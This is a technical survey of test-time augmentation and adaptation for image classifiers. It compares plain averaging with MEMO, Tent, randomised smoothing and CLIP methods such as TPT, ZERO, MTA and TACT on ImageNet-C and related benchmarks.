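The searched policies include strong distortions, and the researchers were surprised that distorting a damaged image further helped. Their CIFAR networks had trained on similar distortions, which probably made the distorted copies easier to classify.

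The search was not always necessary. With 100 copies, RandAugment at a single tuned strength gave WideResNet an error of 26.42% on CIFAR-100-C, slightly lower than the searched policy. With five copies, its error was 29.59%, higher than the 29.29% from random crops and flips.

On ImageNet-C, random crops made all three networks worse, especially when few copies were used. With five copies, ResNet-50's score rose from 68.7 to 72.3 and EfficientNet-B5's from 55.9 to 60.9 (lower is better). The searched policy lowered the scores by 1.4 to 2.1 points with 20 copies, but with five it still raised ResNet-50's score to 69.9.

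### Cropping an image twice

The likely cause is the pre-cropping, which leaves (224/256)², or about 77%, of the area of a square photograph. The single prediction uses all of the remaining area, and each further crop covers only part of it.

Molchanov and colleagues kept the crop sizes they had chosen for full photographs. ImageNet-C images are already cropped, so a crop that takes half of one shows only about 38% of the original square photograph. They suggest rebuilding the benchmark from full-size corrupted photographs, which would also test their explanation directly.

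Plain averaging has failed on ImageNet-C with AugMix as well as with random crops. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) mainly studies a way of updating the model, but it also reports plain averaging over 64 copies made with AugMix. The table compares this averaging with a single prediction on ImageNet-C and on two collections of undamaged but difficult images, ImageNet-R (artistic and other renditions of objects) and ImageNet-A. The figures are mean corruption errors for ImageNet-C and error rates (%) for the others.

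| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 77.9 | 63.9 → 61.3 | 100.0 → 98.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 → 55.2 | 53.2 → 51.0 | 96.1 → 93.5 |
| ResNet-50 trained with MoEx and CutMix | 74.8 → 75.7 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 91.9 → 89.5 |
| RVT-small, a vision transformer | 49.4 → 53.0 | 52.3 → 49.0 | 73.9 → 68.9 |

Averaging hurt all four networks on ImageNet-C and helped all four on the other collections, so unfamiliar images alone don't explain the harm. The first ImageNet-A result means little, because that network got every image wrong without averaging and its accuracy couldn't fall. Pre-cropping could explain the pattern if the copies included random crops, which often accompany AugMix, but the paper doesn't say whether they did. The AugMix distortions may also have added to the corruption already in the images.

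Milder crops may be safe, since ten-crop evaluation helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C in Kim and colleagues' tests. But their score for a single prediction, 78.9, is worse than the 76.7 that Zhang and colleagues report, so the two groups may have prepared the images or the network differently.

### Damage that every copy inherits

A photographer can reduce noise by averaging several exposures of the same scene, because the noise differs in each exposure. Averaging ten exposures cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Ten copies of one noisy photograph all contain the same noise, so averaging a classifier's predictions on them does not have this effect.

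Suppose the logit for the true class is 2 higher than the next highest on an undamaged photograph, and fog lowers this gap by 3 on every augmented copy. The gap may be 0.5 on one copy and −2 on another, but the average approaches −1 as the user adds copies, so adding more does not correct the label.

Severe damage seems to produce more of these shared errors. Zhang and colleagues averaged a ResNet-26's predictions over 32 AugMix copies of each CIFAR-10-C image. Averaging removed 21% of the errors on undamaged images, 18% at the mildest severity and 7% at the highest.

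*Mint* (2025) suggests one reason in its study of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. On ImageNet-C, the accuracy of a large CLIP model had a correlation of 0.93 with how far apart the classes lay in its image features. If corruption pushes the classes together, it probably does so for every augmented copy of the image.

### Results by kind of damage

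Averaging works better on some kinds of corruption than others. The table gives ResNet-26's error rates (%) for a single prediction and for the averaged prediction.

| | Mildest, single | Mildest, average | Most severe, single | Most severe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20.8 | 15.8 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| Shot noise | 16.5 | 12.8 | 44.8 | 39.6 |
| Impulse noise | 15.8 | 11.8 | 50.3 | 42.9 |
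| Defocus blur | 9.2 | 7.3 | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 38.9 | 35.1 | 47.7 | 44.7 |
| Motion blur | 11.8 | 10.8 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 12.8 | 12.5 | 24.1 | 26.3 |
| Snow | 13.9 | 11.0 | 24.1 | 21.4 |
| Frost | 13.4 | 10.8 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| Fog | 9.7 | 7.4 | 28.0 | 23.3 |
| Brightness | 9.4 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 12.1 |
| Contrast | 9.6 | 7.7 | 29.7 | 32.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 13.1 | 11.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
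| Pixelation | 12.0 | 9.2 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| JPEG compression | 16.4 | 12.5 | 28.3 | 21.7 |

Averaging helped with all 15 kinds of corruption at the mildest severity, but it worsened results for four of them at the highest. These figures come from one small network and one augmentation policy. The explanations below are plausible but untested, because Zhang and colleagues did not try the transformations one at a time.

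**Noise.** Smoothing or shrinking an image can reduce noise. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging four pixels halves its standard deviation. AugMix may also reduce noise as a side effect, since each copy overlays several slightly displaced versions of the image. That would help explain the gains of 5 to 7 points at the highest severity. For impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the median of neighbouring pixels usually works better than the mean.

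**Blur.** Sharpening can partly reverse mild blur, but it can't restore lost detail, and it amplifies any noise. Overlaying displaced versions of an image produces something that looks like a blur, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. AugMix copies of a blurred image may therefore be even blurrier, which would explain the losses on defocus, motion and zoom blur. Averaging helped on frosted glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels at random and behaves more like noise. Outdated batch normalisation statistics can't explain the losses, because this ResNet-26 uses group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image.

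**Weather.** Fog makes an image paler and flatter, so stretching the contrast can partly reverse this. Darkening can correct excess brightness, except where pixels are already pure white. Snow and frost cover parts of the scene. A crop may leave out a covered area, but no simple transformation can reveal what is behind it. In *SteeringTTA* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to clean up damaged ImageNet images before classifying them, combining the final predictions also helped most on weather, adding up to 8.8 points compared with one or two on average.

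**Digital damage.** Averaging raised the error on low-contrast images by 3.2 points at the highest severity, although low contrast should be the easiest digital damage to fix, by stretching the pixel values back to their full range. This may be because only some copies received that correction, while overlaying reduced the contrast of others further. Light smoothing can soften the block edges that JPEG compression leaves. Shrinking a pixelated image until each block becomes one pixel removes the blocks but doesn't restore the lost detail. Elastic distortion moves each part of the image by a different random amount, so a single rotation or shift can't undo it.

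### Augmentations that resemble the benchmark

A good score on ImageNet-C can overstate how well a system will handle other kinds of corruption. Researchers usually exclude the benchmark's corruptions from their training augmentations, but Mintun and colleagues show that this precaution isn't enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with various augmentations other than motion blur, then tested them on motion-blurred images. Networks trained with overlaid geometric changes did much better than one trained without them, while colour changes gave no benefit.

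To measure this resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network. For each transformation they computed the average change in that layer's features over 100 images. Call this list of numbers f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a kind of corruption is then

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

The average covers 100 random instances c of the corruption, and the minimum covers 100,000 samples from the augmentation method. The researchers use the minimum because a network can learn even when only a small share of its training examples are relevant. In one experiment, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

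Across networks trained with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 kinds of corruption. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

The researchers then built ImageNet-C-bar, a test set with ten new kinds of corruption, such as plasma patterns, sparkles and checkerboards. From 30 candidates, they chose the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, and they set the severities so that both test sets would be about equally hard for a ResNet-50 with standard training. The table gives plain error rates (%).

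| Training augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix cut it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and still by 5.3 on the new corruptions. Five other networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, which is evidence that the new set isn't simply harder.

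These results are about training, where a network learns to cope with blur by seeing blurred images. At test time, an augmentation that resembles the corruption can hurt, because blurring an already blurred image makes it worse. The augmentation needs to reverse the damage to help.

A test-time policy can still suit one benchmark better than another. Molchanov and colleagues' candidate transformations included changes of contrast, brightness and sharpness, which could reverse some of the damage in ImageNet-C. The augmentations used to train their networks also overlapped slightly with ImageNet-C's corruptions. Every policy ran on the same networks, so this overlap doesn't unfairly favour any one policy, but the gains might be smaller on images with sparkles or checkerboards.

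### Newer benchmarks

The robustness survey by Wang and colleagues describes two other alternatives to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC accounts for scene geometry, so blur, for example, can affect near and distant objects differently. Continuously Changing Corruptions applies corruptions in pairs and varies their severity over time. A transformation that reverses one corruption in a pair may worsen the other, as when sharpening a blurred image amplifies its noise.

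Some recent papers, including *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), report results on both the old corruptions and the newer, dissimilar ones. But published measurements of plain averaging on the newer ones are hard to find, so its value there is largely unknown.

The original benchmark is also difficult for large pretrained models. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, without averaging or adaptation, classified only 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Its accuracy was 55.0% on images with altered brightness and 13.0% on images with Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues found that larger models gain very little robustness for the extra computation they need.

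### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, each made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the most common label. This vote guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the predicted label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how large a change the guarantee covers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

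Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The label stays the same for every image within a distance R of the original:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the earlier formula for label-only models. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

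With two classes, the proof bounds how far an attacker could lower the winning label's share of the vote by moving the image a distance d. In the worst case, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. For d = 0.5 in the example, that share is Φ(0.28), or 61%, so the label still wins. At d = 0.64 it reaches 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote probabilities alone.

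A radius of 0.64 is small for a whole photograph. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and a change of that size spread evenly would alter each by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The guarantee is meant for attacks that people can't see. Even faint noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale, moves the image by about 19, or 30 times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover the damage in ImageNet-C.

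#### The number of copies

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. If all n copies get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). This is 0.933 for 100 copies, which caps the radius at 1.5σ, and 0.99993 for 100,000 copies, which caps it at 3.8σ.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. To limit mistakes from sampling, the method gave no answer when the vote was too close. This happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

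#### Training on noise

Unlike ordinary test-time augmentation, randomised smoothing works poorly on most ready-made classifiers. The noise is far stronger than anything in a normal training set, so the network may mislabel most of the copies. The guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed label may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same level of noise. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of images that are classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

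| Radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of undamaged images right, so even the lowest noise level reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

Later researchers found better ways to train on noise, or avoided retraining the classifier by removing the noise from each copy first. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) traces the second approach to Salman and colleagues, who put a denoising network in front of the classifier in 2020. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius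 of 0.5, compared with 49% in 2019.

Cleaned copies still differ from real photographs, and the difference grows with the noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier on the noise patterns that mislead it most after cleaning. They report the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

More votes can raise certified accuracy while lowering accuracy on undamaged images. This happened in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) when the number of votes went from one to five, using a classifier that gets 88.6% of undamaged ImageNet images right. According to the paper, extra votes make the correct label more certain on easy images. They presumably also make the wrong label more certain on hard images, where most copies are mislabeled, as Mattei and Garreau's result on averaging would predict.

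## Averaging compared with adapting the model to the test image

Test-time adaptation changes the network itself, so it can sometimes correct an error that the network makes on every copy, which averaging can't do. On corrupted images, adaptation has reduced errors much more than plain averaging, especially when it could use a batch of images with the same damage. With CLIP, most of the gain has come from choosing and combining the copies, and the weight update has added little.

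### How MEMO works

MEMO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adapts a whole network to one image:

1. Make B copies of the image with AugMix (64 for most of the ImageNet networks).
2. Run the network on every copy and average the probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of the average, and change all the weights by one gradient step that lowers it.
4. Predict on the original image with the changed weights.
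5. Restore the old weights before the next image.

The first two steps are ordinary test-time augmentation.

The entropy of the averaged prediction can differ from the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose the network is certain that one copy shows a cat and another shows a fox. Each prediction has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is also 0 and cannot be lowered. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its entropy reaches 0 only if the network is certain and gives the same answer on every copy.

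To lower this entropy, the gradient step favours the classes that already lead in the average. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, derive the direction. On copy m, the step pushes the logit of class c in proportion to

p_{m,c} · [log p̄_c − Σ_k p_{m,k} log p̄_k]

where p̄ is the averaged prediction. In the first cat example, the original had probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.50 for fox and 0.10 for dog, and the average was 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. The formula gives the original 0.21 for cat, −0.06 for fox and −0.15 for dog. Adding these amounts to its logits would change its probabilities to 0.47, 0.45 and 0.08, so the label would change from fox to cat. MEMO changes weights instead of logits, so the real changes would differ, but this is how the majority of the copies can correct the prediction on the original.

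The formula also gives zero when the classes are exactly tied in the average, and for any copy on which the network is completely certain. Both conditions hold for the two copies with opposite labels, so MEMO could not resolve their disagreement.

### Normalisation statistics and Tent

Batch-normalisation adaptation leaves the weights alone and updates the stored means and variances. With one test image, Zhang and colleagues use

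new statistic = N/(N + 1) × stored statistic + 1/(N + 1) × test image's statistic

Setting N to 16 makes the stored statistics count as 16 images, so a single test image gets a weight of 1/17, or about 6%. If a layer's stored mean is 2 and a blurred image has a mean of 1, the new mean is 1.94. The weight is small because statistics from one image are noisy. With 256 test images and N = 256, the stored and new statistics count equally, so if the test images also had a mean of 1, the new mean would be 1.5. MEMO includes the single-image version by default when a network has batch normalisation.

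Tent, a method from 2021, computes the normalisation statistics from a batch of test images and also takes gradient steps to lower the average entropy of the predictions on that batch. These steps change only the learned scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. The "online" version keeps its changes from batch to batch, while the "episodic" version resets the network after each batch.

### Results on three versions of ImageNet

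Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on four networks. Plain averaging, single-image normalisation and MEMO each use one test image at a time. Full normalisation adaptation uses batches of 256, and Tent uses batches of 64. In this comparison, Tent keeps updating the model throughout the test. The table gives mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C, and the column headings name any special training.

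| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50, MoEx and CutMix | RVT-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 76.7 | 53.6 | 74.8 | 49.4 |
| Plain averaging | 77.9 | 55.2 | 75.7 | 53.0 |
| Normalisation, 1 image | 71.4 | 51.3 | 71.0 | 48.0 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 49.8 | 69.1 | 40.6 |
| Normalisation, 256 images | 61.6 | 45.4 | 60.9 | 44.3 |
| Tent, online | 54.4 | 43.5 | 54.0 | 46.8 |

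MEMO beat plain averaging by 5 to 12 points, but most of its gain on the three ResNets came from adjusting the normalisation statistics. On the standard ResNet-50, this adjustment accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points, and the gradient step and the copies account for the other 1.5. Zhang and colleagues did not report averaging with the adjusted statistics, which would have been a fairer comparison. On RVT-small, the adjustment accounts for only 1.4 of MEMO's 8.8 points.

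A batch helps on ImageNet-C because its images share one kind of damage, so their statistics show how that damage shifts the activations. Tent also gained a lot from keeping its updates from earlier batches. Resetting the standard ResNet-50 after each batch worsened the score from 54.4 to 64.7 (lower is better).

The next two tables give error rates in per cent.

| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50, MoEx and CutMix | RVT-small |
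|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 63.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| Plain averaging | 61.3 | 51.0 | 62.7 | 49.0 |
| Normalisation, 1 image | 61.1 | 51.2 | 62.6 | 51.1 |
| MEMO | 58.8 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 43.8 |
| Normalisation, 256 images | 59.7 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| Tent, online | 57.7 | 46.9 | 58.7 | 50.7 |

| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50, MoEx and CutMix | RVT-small |
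|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 100.0 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| Plain averaging | 98.4 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 68.9 |
| Normalisation, 1 image | 99.4 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 99.1 | 94.8 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| Normalisation, 256 images | 99.8 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 78.3 |
| Tent, online | 99.8 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 82.1 |

MEMO was the best single-image method for every network on the artistic images of ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, plain averaging did better than MEMO for three of the four networks. The batch methods made most of these networks worse, presumably because difficult photographs don't share a type of damage that the statistics could capture.

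The better method on ImageNet-A differed between two larger ResNeXt-101 networks. For the network trained only on ImageNet, averaging reduced the error from 90.0% to 83.2%, while MEMO reduced it to 84.3%. For the one pretrained on billions of Instagram images, averaging reduced the error from 54.9% to 49.1%, while MEMO reduced it to 43.2%. This was MEMO's clearest advantage over averaging on this dataset, and MEMO achieved it without the normalisation step, which on its own raised the error to 58.9%.

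### What the gradient step adds

The CIFAR-10 experiments separate the effects better because their ResNet-26 has no batch normalisation to adapt. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the same ten classes. Test-time training is an older method that needs a specially trained network. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 9.2 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
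| Plain averaging | 7.3 | 14.8 | 19.9 |
| Test-time training | 7.9 | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| MEMO | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| MEMO, lowering the average entropy instead | 7.6 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| MEMO, rewarding agreement only | 7.6 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| MEMO, crops and flips instead of AugMix | 7.2 | 14.6 | 20.2 |

The gradient step gained almost nothing over averaging on undamaged images, and 0.3 points on damaged ones. Its advantage was largest where averaging raised the error. On the most severe low-contrast images, which averaging made worse, MEMO lowered the error by 1.4 points. On severe defocus blur, MEMO raised the error by 2.3 points, while averaging raised it by 4.2. MEMO probably does better here because it makes its final prediction on the original image, which doesn't have the copies' extra distortion.

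The choice between the two entropies makes less difference in practice than in the example of opposite labels. On RVT-small, lowering the average entropy gave 41.2 on ImageNet-C, compared with MEMO's 40.6, and was very slightly better on ImageNet-A. Predictions for real copies seldom split evenly between confident answers, so both objectives usually change the model in similar ways.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Tent on single images without augmented copies. With adjusted statistics, its error on ImageNet-C was 70.4 for the standard ResNet-50, close to MEMO's 69.9, but 47.9 for the transformer RVT-small, much worse than MEMO's 40.6. The copies seem to matter much more for the transformer, but Tent also changes far fewer weights than MEMO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copies.

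On a ResNet-50 with 64 copies of each image, MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image and averaging took 0.77. With four copies, they took 0.10 and 0.06 seconds. Most of the time with 64 copies was spent making the copies one after another, so a faster AugMix program would speed up both methods and make the gradient step a larger share of MEMO's time. Adjusting the statistics from one image took 0.025 seconds. MEMO also needs labelled images to choose the learning rate and other settings. For this, the researchers used images with four kinds of corruption held out of the main test.

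### How adaptation fails

*Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) points out that a model can trivially minimise entropy by giving every image the same label. If a network always predicts "cat" with complete certainty, both entropies are zero.

Resetting the weights after each image helps keep the network from collapsing to a single label. When Zhang and colleagues let MEMO's changes accumulate in preliminary tests, the network tended to predict one label with maximum confidence. Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) found the same in *REALM* with both MEMO and Tent on CIFAR-10 images with severe Gaussian noise. They fed the images to the network one at a time, and it soon gave all of them the same label.

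They trace the collapse to a few noisy, high-entropy images early in the stream, which cause large, unreliable updates. An earlier method, EATA, skips images whose entropy exceeds a threshold. This is safer, but it slows learning when most images are difficult and can bias the updates towards classes that are already easy for the network. REALM keeps every image's entropy in the objective but uses a loss that grows more slowly at high values, so outliers count for less. More recently, *ZeroSiam* (2025) changes the architecture used during adaptation to prevent collapse.

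Normalisation statistics also become less reliable as batches get smaller. According to Seto and colleagues, many methods that update normalisation layers need more than 64 images at a time. Adjusting more of the model's weights doesn't necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues let Tent change all of RVT-small's weights, the score on ImageNet-C improved from 46.8 to 44.7 (lower is better), but the error on ImageNet-R rose from 50.7% to 74.1%.

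Changing conditions should be difficult for any method that carries over information from earlier images. A network on a car might adapt to fog just before the car enters a tunnel, where statistics from foggy images would be wrong. Mixed batches raise a similar problem, because their average statistics may suit none of the images. The ImageNet-C results in the tables don't test either case. Plain averaging has neither weakness, since its prediction for an image doesn't depend on any other image.

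### CLIP and test-time prompt tuning

CLIP's image network computes features for the image, and its text network computes them for class descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". The closest match gives the label. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from 2022, applies MEMO's idea to the description:

1. Make 63 random crops and flips, and add the original.
2. Keep the 10% of versions with the lowest entropy, which is six.
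3. Average their predictions and take a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average, changing only the numbers that represent the words "a photo of a".
4. Classify the original with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

Two papers from 2024 argue that the gradient step is unnecessary. *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) found that the averaged prediction kept the same label after the step for 91% to 97% of images on five datasets. This is expected, because the step favours the leading class. TPT's final prediction uses the original image, so at best the step trains the model to make the same prediction from that image as the average already gave.

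Their alternative, ZERO, keeps the most confident 30% of the versions and takes a majority vote. Despite the paper's title, ZERO changes no weights or statistics, so it is a form of test-time augmentation. Its name refers to setting the softmax temperature to zero, which gives each version's top class a probability of 1. The researchers chose this because CLIP was overconfident on the retained versions, which made its probabilities a poor basis for weighting them.

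MTA, by Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, combines image features instead of labels. It looks for a point m where the copies' features f_p are densest, by repeatedly computing

m = Σ_p y_p K(f_p − m) f_p / Σ_p y_p K(f_p − m)

K is largest for copies close to m. A copy's weight y_p is larger when the copy lies near m and its prediction resembles those of other heavily weighted copies. A crop that shows only background often lies far from the other copies and gets a small weight. CLIP then classifies m as if it were the image.

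The table gives accuracy in per cent for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image network. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, and the last column gives the average accuracy over ten specialised datasets, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images. The MTA figures come from Zanella and Ben Ayed, and the others from Farina and colleagues. The two groups' results for TPT differ by at most 0.14 points on the five ImageNet sets.

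| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 66.73 | 47.87 | 60.86 | 73.98 | 46.09 | 63.58 |
| TPT | 68.98 | 54.77 | 63.45 | 77.06 | 47.94 | 64.78 |
| MTA | 69.29 | 57.41 | 63.61 | 76.92 | 48.58 | 64.63 |
| ZERO | 69.31 | 59.61 | 64.16 | 77.22 | 48.40 | 64.21 |
| Original, seven prompts | 68.34 | 49.89 | 61.88 | 77.65 | 48.24 | 65.20 |
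| ZERO, seven prompts | 71.17 | 62.75 | 65.23 | 80.75 | 50.59 | 65.52 |

ZERO beat TPT on all five ImageNet sets, and MTA beat TPT on four. TPT had a small lead on the specialised datasets, but only because of the satellite images in EuroSAT, where ZERO's accuracy fell to 34.3%, from 42.0% with the original image alone. Without EuroSAT, ZERO and MTA both average 67.5% and TPT averages 67.2%. Farina and colleagues attribute the failure partly to augmentations that suit satellite images poorly.

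Using seven hand-written descriptions per class, without augmented copies of the test image, also beat TPT on the specialised datasets. Of the improvements in the table, this one requires the least computation, because the text features can be stored once and reused for every image.

ZERO took 0.06 seconds per ImageNet image and used 1.4 GB of memory, while TPT took 0.57 seconds and used 17.7 GB. TPT is slow because it must rerun the text network for all 1,000 classes each time the prompt changes, and must also pass the gradient back through that network.

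### Confidence after lowering entropy

Lowering entropy raises confidence whether or not the label is right. Suppose a classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 two-class images and labels 60 of them correctly. Raising the confidence to 0.80 without changing any labels would lower the entropy from 0.67 to 0.50, but it would also raise the calibration error from 0 to 0.20 and worsen the log-likelihood from −0.67 to −0.78. Plain averaging usually lowers confidence, because predictions for the augmented copies disagree.

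TPT's optimiser adds to the risk. It restarts for each image, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam show that this makes its first step nearly the same size regardless of how large the gradient is. An image with two nearly tied classes therefore gets about as large a change as one with a clear leader.

Selecting confident copies also causes overconfidence, even before any gradient step. Farina and colleagues measured CLIP's expected calibration error on five datasets. It was between 1.9% and 8.3% on the original images and between 9.6% and 22.2% on the copies that TPT's filter keeps. Accuracy on those copies was about the same or better, so the higher calibration error came from inflated confidence. These figures don't measure what the gradient step adds.

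Two papers try to correct the confidence of adapted models. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) applies temperature scaling to test-time prompt tuning. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) uses a separate temperature for each image and needs no labels. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of an image's prediction, the method divides the logits by the temperature that restores the original entropy. In the example, a temperature of 3.4 would bring the confidence back from 0.80 to 0.60 without changing the predicted labels. The restored confidence is only as well calibrated as the model was before adaptation, and it may be too low if adaptation has corrected many predicted labels.

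### Removing what varies between copies

In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (TACT, October 2025), Liu, Qiao and colleagues use augmented copies of a test image to identify features the classifier should ignore. They assume that the transformations change only irrelevant features, such as the colour of a stain on a tissue slide. TACT finds the directions in which the copies' features vary most and removes them from the image's features and from the class prototypes (the final layer's weights for each class). It then averages the trimmed prototypes over the test images seen so far.

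Suppose a cat image has the features (3, 1), its two copies have (1, 1) and (5, 1), and the prototypes are (0, 2) for cat and (1, 0) for fox. Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the original image a score of 2 for cat and 3 for fox. Averaging the three sets of features gives (3, 1) again, so the label is still fox. TACT instead removes the first number, because only that number varies between copies. This leaves (0, 1) for the image, (0, 2) for cat and (0, 0) for fox, so cat wins by 2 to 0. Trimming can therefore correct an error that averaging doesn't, but it can also remove useful evidence, such as colour when it helps to identify a strawberry.

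The table gives accuracy in per cent for a vision transformer. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue with or without tumour from different hospitals. SHOT is an older method that updates the model's weights.

| | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.31 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Tent | 62.29 | 42.08 | 63.09 |
| SHOT | 80.28 | 48.79 | 63.32 |
| TACT | 70.17 | 43.59 | 63.33 |
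| TACT with weight updates | 83.70 | 48.81 | 63.44 |

TACT did best where Liu and colleagues knew how the training and test images differed. For Camelyon17 they varied the stain colours, and trimming the image's features alone, which needs no other test images, gave 69.43%. On ImageNet-R they used general-purpose augmentations and gained 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues gained 1.8 to 3.3 points on the same dataset with plain averaging, but they used different networks, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include plain averaging, so it doesn't show that trimming is better.

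Their results also show how unreliable adaptation can be. On ImageNet-R, five of the ten rival methods did slightly worse than no adaptation, even though the researchers used the settings that gave each method its best result, which a user without labels couldn't identify. On a dataset of online comments, SHOT reduced accuracy on the worst-served group from 55.4% to 13.9%.

### Where plain averaging stands in 2026

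For CLIP, recent evidence favours averaging over weight updates if the user selects which copies to average. Sukumar and Thayasiyam varied one stage of the process at a time on ImageNet-A. Selecting copies raised accuracy by 18.94 percentage points, the method of combining them changed it by 2.13 points, and the gradient step lowered it by 0.03 points. Without selection, accuracy was about 40%, below the 47.9% that Farina and colleagues measured with the original image alone. Some crops cover as little as 8% of the picture, so a plain average of all 64 versions includes many that miss the object.

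They also applied MEMO's gradient step in 54 settings, and it never improved the averaged prediction. This is consistent with MEMO's gains, which are for predictions on the original image. It suggests that users with enough compute to average gain little by taking the step as well. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) similarly reports that stronger updates, including up to 20 steps per image, brought limited and diminishing gains, and that the amount and quality of the test-time evidence mattered more.

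Confidence is still a weak way to select copies. In 49% to 73% of the errors in Sukumar and Thayasiyam's tests, the averaged prediction was wrong but the prediction for at least one copy was right. On those images, low entropy picked out the correct copies no better than chance (AUC 0.503). Ranking copies partly by how much of the picture each crop contains raised average accuracy over 15 datasets by 0.98 percentage points. The researchers tuned two settings for this rule and none for the baseline, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

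Updating the model may still help when it generates text about images. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages the predictions for each word over augmented inputs, then trains the model on the resulting answers. The paper reports larger gains from this training than from averaging alone.

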